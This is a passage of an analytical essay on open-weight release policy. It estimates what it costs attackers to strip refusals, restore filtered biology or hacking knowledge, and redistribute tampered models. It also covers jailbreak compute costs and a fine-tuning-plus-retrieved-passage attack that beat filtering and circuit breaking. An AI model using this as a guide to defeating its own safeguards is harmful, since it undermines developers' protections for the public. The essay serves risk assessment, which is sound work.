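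An attacker has to break only one model, but a researcher comparing defenses must attack many models in many ways, which multiplies the cost. With 21 models, nine attacks and 40 settings, the main *TamperBench* comparison involves up to 7,560 trials. At $22 of computing per trial, the amount the filtered models withstood, the comparison would cost about $166,000. At $1,000 per trial, it would cost more than $7.5 million.

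Researchers keep these costs down by working with small models, which limits how much it makes sense to spend on an attack. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 15,600 chip-hours to train from scratch, or $39,000 at $2.50 an hour. An attacker with $1 million could train such a model without the filter about 25 times. Researchers would therefore learn little about whether filtering works from a million-dollar attack on a model of this size. Large budgets only make sense for large models, which few academic groups can afford to train.

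A better test for a small model might be to give the attacker 1% to 10% of the original training cost, as the LessWrong commenter proposed. The 10,000-step attack used about 0.06% of the model's training tokens. One percent would be 5.5 billion tokens and cost about $400, and 10% would cost about $4,000. A research group could afford either amount, and both would come closer to the "significant fraction" of pre-training that Tamirisa and colleagues set as the upper limit on their attacker's spending.

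A new defense is also easier to compare with earlier ones if its inventors attack it with the same data and number of steps that others have used. A common size for a fine-tuning dataset is 10,000 examples. Before 2024, most defenses failed within a few dozen steps, so 1,000 steps was enough to rank them, while a test that every defense failed would not have shown which ones were stronger.

These are good reasons for choosing a research budget but poor ones for choosing an attacker budget. A researcher mainly wants to know which of two defenses lasts longer, which a short attack can show. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know whether a particular attacker would run out of money before succeeding, so the test attack must run at least as long as that attacker could afford.

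### Why steps are a poor measure of cost

The amount of work in a step depends on the batch size, which is the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment, and on the length of those examples. In the comparison that O'Brien and colleagues compiled, one study ran up to 3,000 steps with one example per batch, and another ran up to 1,000 steps with 64. The attack with more steps processed up to 3,000 examples, and the one with fewer steps processed up to 64,000.

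Which attack looks larger can depend on the unit. O'Brien and colleagues ran twice as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues ran in their longest attacks, and used almost four times as many tokens. But Tamirisa and colleagues used larger batches of shorter passages, so their longest attacks processed about 320,000 passages, twice as many as the other attack. O'Brien and colleagues describe their attack as the largest by steps multiplied by batch size, but they list only 500 steps for Tamirisa and colleagues' TAR paper. They may have used a different version of the paper, since the 2024 version describes attacks ten times as long.

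A step count also leaves out the size of the model. If a method withstands 5,000 steps on a small model, a developer can't assume that it will withstand the same number of steps or the same spending on a large one.

The quality of the training data also matters. In the original test, 10,000 harmful examples failed to break Representation Noising, but Qi and colleagues largely broke it with 100 harmless ones. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which the choice of training examples strongly affected an attack's success. A budget measured in training steps doesn't account for these differences, and it can't describe forms of tampering that involve no training.

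Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose measuring an attacker's budget in arithmetic operations. They adapt the idea of a "work factor" from computer security, where engineers rate a system by the effort needed to break it. Their risk-compute curve plots the share of attacks that have succeeded against the average number of operations performed so far. It shows how much computation it takes for half of the attacks to succeed.

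Studies of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, usually report how many attempts an attack needs, as if every attempt took the same amount of computation. In one test on an 8-billion-parameter model, an attack that searches for effective text by calculating gradients needed about 521 trillion operations to reach a 50% success rate, while ready-made prompt templates needed about 41 trillion. Within the limit of ten attempts, the gradient attack succeeded 52% of the time and the templates 67%, so comparing attempts alone would make the two look fairly similar, even though the gradient attack needed about 13 times as much computation.

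Model size also affected the two attacks differently. When Ehghaghi and colleagues moved from a 0.5-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one, the computing needed rose twentyfold for the gradient attack but less than threefold for the templates. An evaluator who measured only the gradient attack would overestimate how much harder the larger model was to break, because an attacker would use the templates instead.

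These amounts of compute are tiny compared with what a fine-tuning run uses. Even 521 trillion operations take an H100 little more than a second and cost less than a tenth of a cent. However, a jailbreak has to work again for each new request, while an attacker needs to fine-tune a model only once.

Ehghaghi and colleagues have drawn this kind of curve only for prompts, but it would also be useful for fine-tuning. A developer could plot the greatest harmfulness that testers reach against the total operations they have spent, including failed runs and searches for better settings. This curve would estimate H(b), the greatest harmfulness that someone with a budget of b operations could get out of the model. The developer could then see roughly where the curve crosses the capability threshold φ, and multiply the number of operations at that point by the current price of computing to get a dollar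 cost.

The curve of dangerous capability against attacker spending would probably cross the threshold at a very low budget if the model were protected only by refusals. For a well-filtered model, it might stay low over a wide range of budgets and then rise, or it might never cross the threshold. A single test at 10,000 steps gives only one point on this curve. Tests at $20, $200, $2,000 and $20,000 would show whether extra spending was still making the model more dangerous, which matters a great deal if the assumed attacker can spend more than the testers.

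An operation count also doesn't change with rental prices, so a developer can update the dollar figure later without repeating the test. But the curve would still describe only the testers' methods and data. If an attacker has better training text than the testers, the true curve rises sooner.

### When data costs more than computing

O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to become a key bottleneck for attackers. Instead of collecting their own, they used 24,453 biology papers that WMDP's makers had already chosen. WMDP's makers reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, but that sum also covers chemistry, cybersecurity and writing the test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that assembling a suitable collection could still cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a good deal of experts' time.

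If the texts cost $20,000 and the training run $22, the data accounts for 99.9% of the bill. A free copy of the data would cut this attacker's bill to $22, whereas cheaper chips would barely change it. Developers therefore have some influence over the restoration cost, because they can restrict access to the data. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but not the text they had filtered out, and the WMDP team gives the biology papers only to researchers who apply for access.

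The available data also limits how much of the million-dollar budget an attacker can usefully spend on computing. The whole budget would buy 5.8 × 10^23 operations, enough to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 14 trillion tokens. The WMDP biology papers contain roughly 150 million tokens, so the attacker would have to train on them more than 90,000 times, and a model usually learns little from a text after the first few passes. A sensible attacker would put most of the money into specialists and better texts.

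The earlier example of a $20,000 restoration, with $3,000 for computing, therefore overstated computing's share of the cost. For a small filtered model, computing might cost closer to $100, and nearly all of the money would go to texts and people. A seven-figure budget "in GPU hours", like OpenAI's example, specifies only the computing, which is the easiest part of the attack to price and possibly the least important for a filtered model.

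It is still uncertain how much the cost of data would hold an attacker back. O'Brien and colleagues say nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset relates to the success of the attack. The WMDP papers are a fairly harmless substitute for text with dangerous details. Such text might be much harder to obtain, but an attacker might also need less of it.

An attacker with the right documents may not have to teach the model everything in them. None of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that included a passage with the answer. The combination worked even on models that had both filtered training data and circuit breaking, although circuit breaking on its own had kept the model from using such passages. The attacker would still have to find the passages, so this weakness lowers the cost of training more than the cost of data.

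The need for data only hinders an attacker if the knowledge is missing from the weights, and much of the knowledge TAR had hidden was still there. Hacking data is also fairly easy to find, so the clearest case in which data could cost far more than computing is a model trained on data with the biology filtered out. A developer who has filtered a model could measure this by attacking it with a tenth, a half and then all of the removed text, and recording how much of the capability returns each time.

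## When one party pays for restoration and others download the result

A restoration that takes $20,000 worth of texts and specialists is out of reach for a hobbyist with $1,000. But the hobbyist can get the result for nothing if someone else publishes a restored copy, meaning a tampered version of the model that others can download. The argument that the hobbyist's own budget is therefore irrelevant has four premises:

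1. Whoever restores a capability pays for it only once.
2. Copying the restored model costs almost nothing.
3. At least one party that can afford the restoration is willing to publish the result.
4. People with few resources can use the published copy.

If all four are true, the developer should plan for the richest willing publisher, even if the people it fears are hobbyists. Write u for the feared user's own budget, and p for the largest sum that anyone would spend on restoring this model and then publishing it. The attacker budget is then:

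B = max(u, p).

In the $20,000 example, the model passes the threshold if u is $1,000 and nobody would publish a restored copy, but fails if some company would spend $200,000 and put the result online. p is the most a publisher would spend on altering one model, which for a company worth billions is less than its total wealth. The LessWrong commenter's $1 million for the open-source community can be read as a guess at p.

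### Paying once

The cost of restoration doesn't depend on how many people use the result. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to edit out GLM-5.3's refusals. If it had published the edited model and 10,000 people had downloaded it, the cost would have been 44 cents per person. Even the largest models are easy to copy. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes fit on a two-terabyte drive and take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second.

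Someone has to pay for restoration again for each new model. However, the texts that someone buys to restore filtered knowledge also work on the next model, so publishing them would make later restorations much cheaper. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) counted 178 malicious datasets on Hugging Face. But datasets for removing refusals are much easier to make than good collections on pathogens, so this count is weak evidence that anyone would share a pathogen collection.

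### Who publishes models without refusals

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed, according to an investigation by the publication Transformer. 何 (2026) summarizes the investigation in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. The labels are only a rough guide because uploaders choose their own.

Garcia and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026. They found 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately weakened the refusals, plus 8,164 compressed copies of such models. They did not check GPT-5's classifications by hand. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reached a similar total by another method, and all 84 models its researchers checked at random were uncensored. But its total includes models that never had safeguards. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has more than 19 million downloads,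 but it is an original release from the French company Mistral AI, so its popularity is not evidence of demand for restored copies.

The number of publishers matters more here than the number of models. Garcia and colleagues identified at least 1,055 accounts that had produced originals, most of which had published only one. Production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after a free tool, released in late 2025, automated the work. If n parties can afford a restoration, and each has an independent chance q of carrying it out and publishing the result, the chance that at least one does so is:

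1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each of 1,055 producers independently has a 1% chance of publishing a version of a given model with its refusals removed, the chance that at least one will is more than 99.99%. A developer should therefore expect someone to publish such a version of any popular model.

Some of these publishers are companies with ordinary commercial reasons. The American search company Perplexity made *R1 1776* by retraining the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on which the original followed Chinese government censorship. eWeek quotes the company as saying it could not use R1's reasoning without first dealing with the bias and censorship. Perplexity could have kept the altered model for its own products, but it also published the full weights, which have 671 billion parameters. It reports that the model reasons as well as the original, and the download page showed 57,030 downloads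 in one month. Perplexity set out to remove political refusals, not refusals about weapons. R1 1776 therefore shows that a well-funded company will pay to alter another developer's model and give away the result, but not that such a company would publish a dangerous one.

Garcia and colleagues report that Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, paid the creator of a popular family of uncensored models to make a generally uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The changes reportedly reduced the model's refusal rate to 2.2%. Other people uploaded 73 repackaged copies. At least one of the projects built on Venice's model or service was a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals.

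The free tool's creator says most demand for such models comes from legitimate research, and a security expert quoted by 何 agrees that the models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Both may well be right, but this doesn't weaken the pay-once argument, because criminals can also download a model published for research.

### Who would publish dangerous knowledge

Most people who publish uncensored models don't seem interested in restoring filtered biology knowledge. Garcia and colleagues list uses that include chat, hacking tools, document processing, erotic role-play and coding, but not biology.

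People who want a biological weapon have a reason to restore the knowledge but little reason to share it. A terrorist group that uploaded a restored model would risk alerting the authorities and gain nothing unless it hoped to inspire attacks by strangers. A state program that uploaded one would give its rivals the same capability. These are guesses about motives, and a single exception would be enough to put a copy online.

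A more likely publisher is an organization with a peaceful use for the knowledge, such as the biology start-up that METR cites as a case outside OpenAI's threat model. Suppose a vaccine company takes a filtered model, spends $200,000 on virology papers, specialists and computing, and publishes the result to attract research partners. Because dual-use biology has peaceful uses, the company would probably put back some of what the original developer had filtered out, and it might not know that any of it was dangerous.

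Research groups already retrain open models on scientific material and publish the results. In 2024, French researchers trained Mistral 7B on about three billion tokens from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and released it as BioMistral. That is about ten times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, although only a small part of a general archive would be hazardous. In 2025, the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse retrained a larger Mistral model to reason about chemistry, trained it to refuse questions about chemical weapons, and published it as ether0.

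Neither is a known case of restoration, because Mistral has not said that it filtered hazardous science out of the original models. But they show that scientists will pay for this sort of retraining and give the model away. If the model's knowledge were dangerous, refusals like ether0's would offer little protection. A company could pay for the expensive part, restoring the knowledge, and a hobbyist could then remove the refusals for a small sum.

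The number of possible publishers is much smaller for biology than for refusals. If 20 organizations could restore a particular model and each had an independent 1% chance of doing so and publishing the result, the chance of a public copy would be about 18%. At 5% each, it would be about 64%. Nobody has a good estimate of either the number of organizations or their chance of publishing, so a developer that counts on nobody publishing is taking a risk of unknown size.

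Someone is more likely to restore and publish a model's hacking knowledge than its biology knowledge. Security companies need models that can attack systems to test their clients' defenses, and much of the training data is public. 何 reports that uploaders already offer versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 for offensive security work. It is unclear whether the uploaders taught these models anything new or only removed refusals. But if filtering left a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro noticeably worse at hacking, a security company would have a reason and the means to repair it.

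### Can hosting platforms remove the copies?

The argument would be weaker if Hugging Face removed restored copies before many people downloaded them. Its content policy prohibits models meant to damage systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that the uploader advertised for offensive cyber operations. According to 何, the same uploader's other altered models stayed up, including a GLM-5.3 version that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes the platform as acting only after users report a model.

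Taking down the original upload also leaves its copies online. In the collection that Garcia and colleagues studied, other people had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, and one prolific producer's models more than nine times. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms. If a model exists in ten places and each copy has an independent 90% chance of removal, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. With three copies, it is 27%.

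Platforms could do better by focusing on the accounts that make the copies. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed versions that Garcia and colleagues found. One has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 uploads, but Garcia and colleagues say that copies of these models persist elsewhere.

Giving users notice of a ban can defeat its purpose. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, announced that it would ban models that recreate real people. Users organized to save the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the files ended up on Hugging Face. Hugging Face later removed some deepfake tools after press investigations, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many others still there. These were popular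 image models, which are usually small files. A language model of more than a terabyte with a few hundred downloads would probably be easier to suppress.

Removal is therefore most likely to work against a rare, openly dangerous upload, such as a model advertised for work on pathogens. It would be much less effective against the vaccine company's model, because the company and the platform might both fail to recognize it as a restored copy until many people had saved it.

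### Would publishers fear liability?

The vaccine company has assets, a public name and lawyers, so it would probably think hard about being sued or prosecuted, while an anonymous hobbyist has much less to fear. Liability may therefore deter the richest publishers first, which would lower p for filtered biology but barely change it for refusals.

There is little sign of deterrence so far. According to Vonk, people who strip GLM-5.3's safeguards and repost it answer to no one. The European Commission's guidelines would not make them providers of a new model, either. License terms also seem to be a weak deterrent. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that application makers were breaching the licenses of at least 25.5% of the uncensored open models they used, though the breaches mostly involved ordinary uncensored chat and role-play. A company might behave very differently if its model could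 help someone make a pathogen.

### What it costs to run a restored copy

A free copy is of little use to someone who can't run it. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3's weights alone need 12 chips. Servers usually hold eight, so the practical minimum is two servers with 16 chips in total.

The estimates below use the same rental price as before, three or four dollars per chip-hour. The purchase estimates use a price of $300,000 to $400,000 for each of the two servers, a combined power draw of 20 kilowatts, and electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

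| Way of running Kimi K3 | Paid at the start | Paid while running |
|---|---|---|
| Renting 16 H200s | Nothing | $48–$64 an hour, or about $35,000–$47,000 a month |
| Owning two eight-chip servers | $600,000–$800,000 | About $2,200 a month for electricity |

Buying would become cheaper than renting after one to two years of constant use. An owner could spend less by keeping the weights in ordinary server memory, but the model would run far more slowly. Further compression would not help much, because the published file already uses only about 4.5 bits per parameter.

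Whether these prices stop anyone depends on the harm. A hobbyist with $1,000 could rent enough chips to run the model for 16 to 20 hours. A microbiology student could ask hundreds of questions in that time, so the running cost gives little protection against someone who only needs advice. But a criminal who wants an agent to work on a company's network for weeks would use up the same $1,000 in less than a day.

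Users can also share the cost of the hardware. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* that a start-up began selling access to altered open models, including GLM-5.3, in September 2026. If such a service rented the chips for Kimi K3 and charged $20 a month, about 1,750 to 2,340 subscribers would cover the rent, provided none used it heavily. Saxe expects criminals to build a similar market. Hosting restores some control because a legal business can keep logs and depends on payment companies, which were able to pressure Civitai, though a criminal host would be harder to reach.

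Running costs are hardly a barrier for small models. Garcia and colleagues found that 41% of the uncensored models in their collection had 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or an ordinary graphics card. Such models are less capable, so for now hardware costs give some protection against harms that require both a very large model and long hours of use. That protection will weaken as smaller models improve.

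### When a hobbyist's budget still matters

The pay-once argument is strong for refusals and much less certain for knowledge, so a developer shouldn't use one budget for both.

| What someone would restore | Likely publisher | Budget to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Answers blocked by refusals | Hobbyists and sellers of uncensored models | None worth setting: treat the refusals as already gone |
| Filtered hacking knowledge | Security companies and researchers | What a security company would spend |
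| Filtered dual-use biology | Possibly a biology company or university laboratory | What such an organization would spend, unless there is good reason to think none would publish |
| Knowledge useful only for weapons, or based on secret data | Nobody with an obvious motive | The feared attacker's own |

A hobbyist's budget is meaningful only for the last kind of knowledge, and only if the developer isn't worried about anyone with more money. For dual-use biology, the developer has to judge how likely it is that someone will restore the model and publish the result. It could make this less likely by giving vetted laboratories access to an unfiltered version on its own servers, since they would then have less reason to restore the public one.

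## What a well-funded attacker could do without the release

A state program with $1 billion could pay for almost any restoration, so a developer that set the attacker budget B that high would never publish a capable model. The usual argument for excluding such attackers is that they could get similar capability without the release. Wallace and colleagues applied this limit in their test of gpt-oss by assuming an attacker who could not train an equivalent model from scratch.

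### The cheapest alternative

An attacker who wants a dangerous capability may be able to train a comparable model, steal one from a company, trick a closed model into helping, or use an open model that is already public. Write A for the cost of the cheapest alternative that would serve the attacker's purpose equally well. After the release, the attacker faces this barrier:

effective barrier = min(C, A).

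Suppose restoring a new model's filtered knowledge costs C = $20,000, but an older open model already has that knowledge and an attacker could remove its refusals for $5,000. The effective barrier is then $5,000, and it would stay there even if the developer raised C to $2 million.

The attacker's cheapest route costs A before the release and min(C, A) afterward, so the release saves the attacker max(0, A − C), which is zero in this example. If there were no older model and the best alternative was an $8 million training run, the release would cut the cost to $20,000. An attacker with $1 billion could have paid for the training run anyway, but one with $1 million could not. The release changes what is possible mainly for attackers whose budgets fall between C and A, which is the argument for leaving richer attackers out of B.

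A is different for each attacker. On RAND's scale, a company whose security stops criminal groups but not leading states might lose its weights to an operation costing $1 million to $10 million. A state has the people for such an operation, unlike a hobbyist. Almost anyone can try to trick a closed model, though this is less reliable than stealing the weights. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking the model or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

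### The retraining ceiling

The retraining ceiling is the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch. Making a safeguard more expensive to remove than that adds no deterrence, because an attacker could train a model instead. Counting only computing, the ceiling is several million dollars for gpt-oss-120b but about $39,000 for O'Brien and colleagues' small filtered models. Even a perfect safeguard on one of those small models would therefore not stop a criminal group with $1 million.

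The practical ceiling may be much lower than the cost of full training, because the attacker needs only the training relevant to the intended harm. Someone who wants help with virology doesn't need a model that can write poetry. If full training costs $8 million and the attacker needs only 10% of it, the ceiling is $800,000.

Nobody seems to have measured s, and it probably varies with the harm. Text about pathogens is a tiny part of a language model's training data, so an attacker could take any capable open model, which can already read and reason, and pay only to train it on the biology. Hacking depends more on general ability. Most of gpt-oss's hacking failures came from weak agent skills, and building those from nothing would take a large share of the original training. But other open models with general agent skills are now available for free, which lowers the ceiling for hacking too.

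The ceiling also falls over time, as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. If the cost of training a model to a given level fell threefold each year, an $8 million run would cost about $890,000 after two years and $300,000 after three. A safeguard that cost $1 million to defeat would stop mattering within two years, and the developer could not strengthen it in copies people had already downloaded. Governments could slow the fall by tracking large training runs, since an attacker who trained their own model would risk discovery.

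### What a state still gains

Most states can't train a leading model. According to chip-import data from the research group Epoch AI, summarized in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. All other countries combined received less than a fifth. The location of chips is an imperfect guide to who uses them, because a government can rent computing abroad. Even so, a state with $50 million and no experienced laboratory probably couldn't train a frontier model.

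For a state like North Korea, the best alternative to the release is usually an existing open model, which can't replace a much more capable one. The availability of alternatives is therefore a reason to leave the United States, China and perhaps a few others out of the set of assumed attackers, but not North Korea.

A cheap tool can also let a capable state do more of what it already does. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model identified the underlying flaws and built attacks that could read a victim's files and steal saved passwords as soon as the victim opened a web page. It succeeded against six Firefox releases, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each.

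A good intelligence agency could already do this with its own staff. But if each exploit took $20,000 of a specialist's time, $1 million would buy 50 exploits made by hand or 1,000 made by the model. Wallace and colleagues expect this kind of harm in cybersecurity, where skilled people are the bottleneck. It is a weaker reason to worry about a state that already runs its own comparable model.

States may also value privacy. The provider of a closed model can notice an operation, close the accounts and warn the targets, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do. The formula could include this risk of exposure as part of A. If exposure would cost a state $5 million in ruined operations, and using a closed model carried a 20% chance of exposure, the closed model would cost $1 million more than its subscription price.

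But an older open model gives the same privacy, so privacy is a reason to worry about a new release only if the new model can do something useful that the older ones can't.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

By late 2026 the best open models were about three to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score on a general index. On December 3, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, a difference in ability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

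The lag in cybersecurity appears to be somewhat longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. In October 2026, Lee and Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The two studies used different tests, so the later figure doesn't mean the gap had widened again.

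The actual lag may be longer than these estimates. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Raschka notes that closed developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

With a six-month lag, an attacker who can't train a model can wait for one at almost no cost. If other developers keep publishing at the same pace, a developer that withholds its weights only delays such an attacker by months. The delay can still be useful. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its closed model Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to selected defenders, who, according to Fasano and colleagues, used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar.

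The length of that head start depends partly on which test one trusts. In June, Uren (2026) argued prematurely, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models had already closed the gap. UK AISI had matched GLM-5.2 only to closed models from before Mythos Preview, and warned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. In August, GLM-5.3 came close to repeating it, at least by Anthropic's count of complete browser exploits.

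### Marginal risk and the Kimi K3 evaluation

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to that of the models and tools already available. It rests on the same comparison as min(C, A), but evaluators usually measure it in test scores, whereas A is in dollars. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed a way to assess it. Evaluators specify the threat, estimate the risk and defenses that exist without open models, and gather evidence of what the new weights add. They then judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions.

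Estimates of what an attacker could do without the release depend on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers don't consistently state which they use. The same model might raise a person's score by 30 points compared with using a search engine, but by only two compared with using last month's open model.

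*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, is a good example of measuring what is already available. It came out on July 23, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before anyone could download the weights. The evaluators compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, then the most capable open model for hacking, and with leading closed American models.

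On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is when a model runs code of its choice on the target. Kimi K3 did this in none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did it in 20 on average. The evaluators also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps, Kimi K3 completed 17 and the best closed models completed 28.5.

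Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, about halfway through the attack, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The most capable closed models had finished it in six or seven out of ten. An attacker who can retry cares more about the occasional complete success than about the average. If the true success rate is 10%, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. UK AISI estimated that a run of the same length with GLM-5.2 cost $46. At that price, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. However, one success in ten attempts is very weak evidence that the rate is 10%, and the simulated network had no defenders to notice the failures.

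The evaluators compared Kimi K3 with closed models whose safeguards they had switched off to measure the models' full ability. Kimi K3 seems to add nothing in that comparison, but few attackers can switch off the safeguards. A state that has stolen the weights can, so the comparison is fair for that state. A criminal group has to use the safeguarded models or GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 was a real improvement for that group. The same release can therefore add almost no risk from the best-funded attackers and a noticeable amount from everyone else.

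The evaluation is a limited guide to release decisions. UK AISI and CAISI call it preliminary, and they used only one benchmark, ExploitBench, for their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability. They describe no fine-tuning of either open model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks even without fine-tuning, but fine-tuning might have improved one model more than the other. OpenAI's evaluation of gpt-oss had a similar problem, because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the rival open models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimated the rivals' worst case, which would have made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison than it was.

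All of this concerns hacking, and UK AISI says its results can't be extended to other capabilities. A developer that has filtered biology out of its model needs to know how much biology other open models can already supply. The filtering protects very little if an equally capable unfiltered model is available. If there is none, A could be close to the retraining ceiling, and tamper resistance would be worth adding.

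### Small increases that add up

A rule based only on marginal risk sets no limit on total risk. Suppose the most dangerous open model scores 40 points, the capability threshold φ is 60, and developers may release any model that scores no more than five points above the most dangerous existing open model. If each release adds three points, the seventh reaches 61 and passes the threshold, even though every developer followed the rule.

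Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI considered gpt-oss's marginal risk small, but wrote that developers should also look at absolute risk, because a series of releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any single large step. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* likens this gradual increase to boiling a frog, and concludes that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against the previous one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

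Recent open models have improved quickly on ExploitBench, assuming CAISI scored them the same way each time. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in June, Kimi K3 scored 32% in July and GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% in August. A rule limiting each release to a ten-point gain over the previous one would have allowed Kimi K3 and stopped GLM-5.3. A rule comparing each release with the best closed models would have allowed both, because both scored lower.

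Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for GLM-5.3's developer, recommend the closed-model comparison. Under their framework, a release well below the closed frontier needs only light evaluation, one that matches it needs standard tests, and one that exceeds it needs the most intensive scrutiny. But the closed frontier keeps moving, so a model well below it in 2026 may be more dangerous than anything that existed in 2024 and would still need only light evaluation. Tse and colleagues accept that small increases can compound, and advise developers to review periodically whether the threshold should change.

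A developer can also justify a release by pointing to competitors' releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking than Kimi K3, and Moonshot could fairly say that it had not extended the frontier, but only because DeepSeek had already done so. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes similar reasoning in some companies' safety frameworks, which let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

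The problem gets worse if developers count releases they merely expect. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company could then behave recklessly, partly because it assumes the others will. A developer might publish in October because it expects a rival to publish in November, while the rival uses the same reasoning to plan its own release.

Some critics reject the whole approach. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* calls it an excuse for building dangerous systems, and offers the analogy of a careless laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The analogy is only partly right, because a second careless laboratory could have its own accident and so roughly doubles the risk, whereas an attacker who already has one open model gains little from another that is equally capable. The criticism is stronger when each new model is slightly better than the last,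 because the small improvements accumulate.

A fixed threshold would stop the accumulation if every developer kept to it, but a single developer would find it harder to apply once a competitor's model has crossed it. If the developer withholds a model that is no better at hacking than GLM-5.3, attackers can still use GLM-5.3, and a practiced team can remove its refusals for a few thousand dollars at most. Withholding a better model keeps A where it is until somebody else publishes one.

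## Whether any budget gives a defensible release line

A release line is the point at which a developer's rule switches from publishing the weights to withholding them. It matters only for a model that would cross the capability threshold φ if someone restored everything the developer removed or blocked. The developer of such a model could publish the weights only if restoration would cost more than a hobbyist's budget (about $10,000), a criminal group's budget (about $1 million) or a fixed share of the cost of retraining. The developer could also draw no line and judge the model as if the restoration had already happened.

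These rules often give different answers. The models in this table are hypothetical. Each would cross φ if restored, and the share of retraining cost is 10%.

| Safeguard | Restoration cost | Retraining cost | $10,000 line | $1 million line | 10% share | No line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | $4,400 | $8 million | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Filtering, small model | $20,000 | $39,000 | Publish | Withhold | Publish | Withhold |
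| Filtering, large model | $20,000 | $8 million | Publish | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Much stronger filtering | $2 million | $8 million | Publish | Publish | Publish | Withhold |

### A hobbyist's budget

Hobbyists far outnumber criminal groups and state programs, and a lone amateur probably gives the police fewer chances to notice a plot than a group that has to recruit people. A safeguard that stopped hobbyists could therefore remove the least predictable part of the risk. The line is also cheap to test. With $1 million, the low end of OpenAI's seven-figure example, a developer could try 100 different attacks at $10,000 each, which would make the testers much less likely to miss a cheap method.

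Even this $10,000 line would take some work to pass. Anthropic's first attempt at removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost less than $5,000 in computing. The largest published attack on filtered models used about $22 of computing by the simplest estimate, so a developer relying on filtering would have to show that data and expertise account for nearly all of the remaining cost.

The line fails if someone richer publishes a restored copy, because the hobbyist then pays nothing. Attack tools can spread in the same way. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on computing while building a realistic test environment and running early trials against Firefox. After that, attacking each version cost about $1,000. Anyone who received the finished setup would pay only the $1,000 per version.

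### A criminal group's budget

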